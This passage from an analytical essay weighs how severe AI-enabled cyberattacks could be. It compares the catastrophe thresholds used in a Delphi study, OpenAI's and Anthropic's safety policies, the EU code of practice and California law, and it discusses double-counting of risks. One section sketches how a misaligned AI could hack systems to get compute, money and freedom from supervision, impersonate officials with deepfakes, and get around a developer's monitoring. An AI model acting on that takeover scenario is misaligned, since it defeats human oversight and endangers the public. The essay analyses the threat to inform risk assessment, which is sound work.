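The financial threshold of $100 billion is also low compared with the threshold of a million deaths. Equating the two implies a value of $100,000 per life, whereas the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 8,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 130 times lower. This favours cyberattacks in any ranking, because they have cost a lot of money and killed few people.

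The same financial threshold for a catastrophe is too high for small countries. More than half of the world's countries produce less than $100 billion a year. A cyberattack could wipe out a year's output in any of them, which might well bring down the state, without reaching that threshold.

The study's political scale has a similar problem. It classes the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", one level below catastrophic, and reserves the top level for a global collapse of democracy or a dictatorship that nobody can remove. The loss of a country's constitutional order could therefore rank below a $100 billion loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They needed a single scale for 24 very different risks, and one based on the survival of states would have been of little use for most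 of them.

### Where companies and regulators set their limits

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These two thresholds are much closer to each other than the two in the Delphi study. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy in practice, and AI must let attackers do something they could not do before.

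OpenAI describes the harm from models rated "Critical", its most dangerous category, differently in each field. In biology, the harm is a new threat that could cause millions of deaths. In cybersecurity, it is a catastrophe that one actor causes by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. OpenAI gives no number of deaths for the cybersecurity case, so the shared rating does not imply the same number of victims.

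According to the 2025 forum post, the Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high", but a model met it within 17 months. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first Critical model, after experts saw it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It released the model two days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

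#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, defined catastrophic risk much as OpenAI later defined severe harm, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2025 version still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy, describing it as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic 2026). The new version relies heavily on published risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

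#### Laws and the EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice helps developers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. According to Chin, it requires them to assess the dangers of hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation is the closest of these to deepfakes, which neither OpenAI's three main risk categories nor Anthropic's 2023 examples cover. The code also treats harm as a concern if it is difficult or impossible to reverse, spreads quickly, or sets off further failures.

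California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets a much lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide.

None of these definitions mentions the survival of states. The AI Act comes fairly close, because it counts serious harm to public security or to society as a whole. So do Liu and colleagues, who describe the risks they test for as threats to public health, national security and "societal stability". A practical reason for the omission is that a company can test whether its model can break into a hardened system, but not whether a country would survive the break-in, which depends on the country's grid, government and enemies. A Critical rating is therefore strong evidence about a model's skill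 but weak evidence about the danger to any particular state.

### Cyberattacks as a means to other catastrophes

Some people think the greatest danger from AI-enabled hacking is what it makes possible afterwards. One of the Delphi experts noted that if a model costs a trillion dollars to train, hacking the company to steal the model would cost far less. The thief could then use it as freely as anyone can use an open-weight model. A group that wanted help with a biological weapon would no longer have to trick a closed model into helping.

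Hacking could also help a misaligned AI take over. The AI would need computers to run on, money and freedom from supervision, and it could get all of these by breaking into other people's systems. The self-copying military agents that Dubber and Lazar describe would already have some of the abilities this would take. Deepfakes might also let the AI pose as an executive or official when it needed a person to do something.

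OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its framework, warning that a model able to work alone for long periods and get around the company's restrictions and monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". If so, skill at hacking, unlike knowledge of biology, may weaken the protections against every other kind of risk.

#### The risk of counting one danger twice

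The reply is that this counts the same danger twice. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 5%, and that in three-fifths of those cases the AI could succeed only by hacking. Adding 3% for cyberattacks to the 5% for takeover would give 8%, but the total is still 5% because it already includes the 3%.

The Delphi study has this problem, because its category of dangerous capabilities explicitly includes hacking and its category of weapons and cyberattacks obviously does too. The chance that at least one of two events happens is:

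P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The estimated chance of a catastrophe is 21.5% for one category and 21.0% for the other, so the chance of a catastrophe in at least one of them could be from 21.5%, if they overlap completely, to 42.5%, if they never occur together. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but did not estimate a combined figure.

The objection is right about the total risk, but it does not make hacking less important. In the takeover example, preventing the hacking would remove three of the five percentage points, whichever category they were counted under. A disaster can also have several necessary causes. If a driver crashes because he was speeding on an icy road, either driving more slowly or gritting the road would have prevented the accident, so the shares of blame can add up to more than 100%.

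Some catastrophes would combine a cyberattack with another kind of threat, and how to classify them is partly a matter of convention. A nuclear war that began with a hack could go under cyberattacks or nuclear weapons, as long as nobody counts it under both. A pandemic made with a stolen AI model fits better under biological weapons, because the thief or a buyer would still have to decide to make and release a disease. The defences also differ, since spare electrical transformers and paper records would help a country through a blackout but would not prevent the theft of a model. Preventing theft depends on security at a handful of AI companies.
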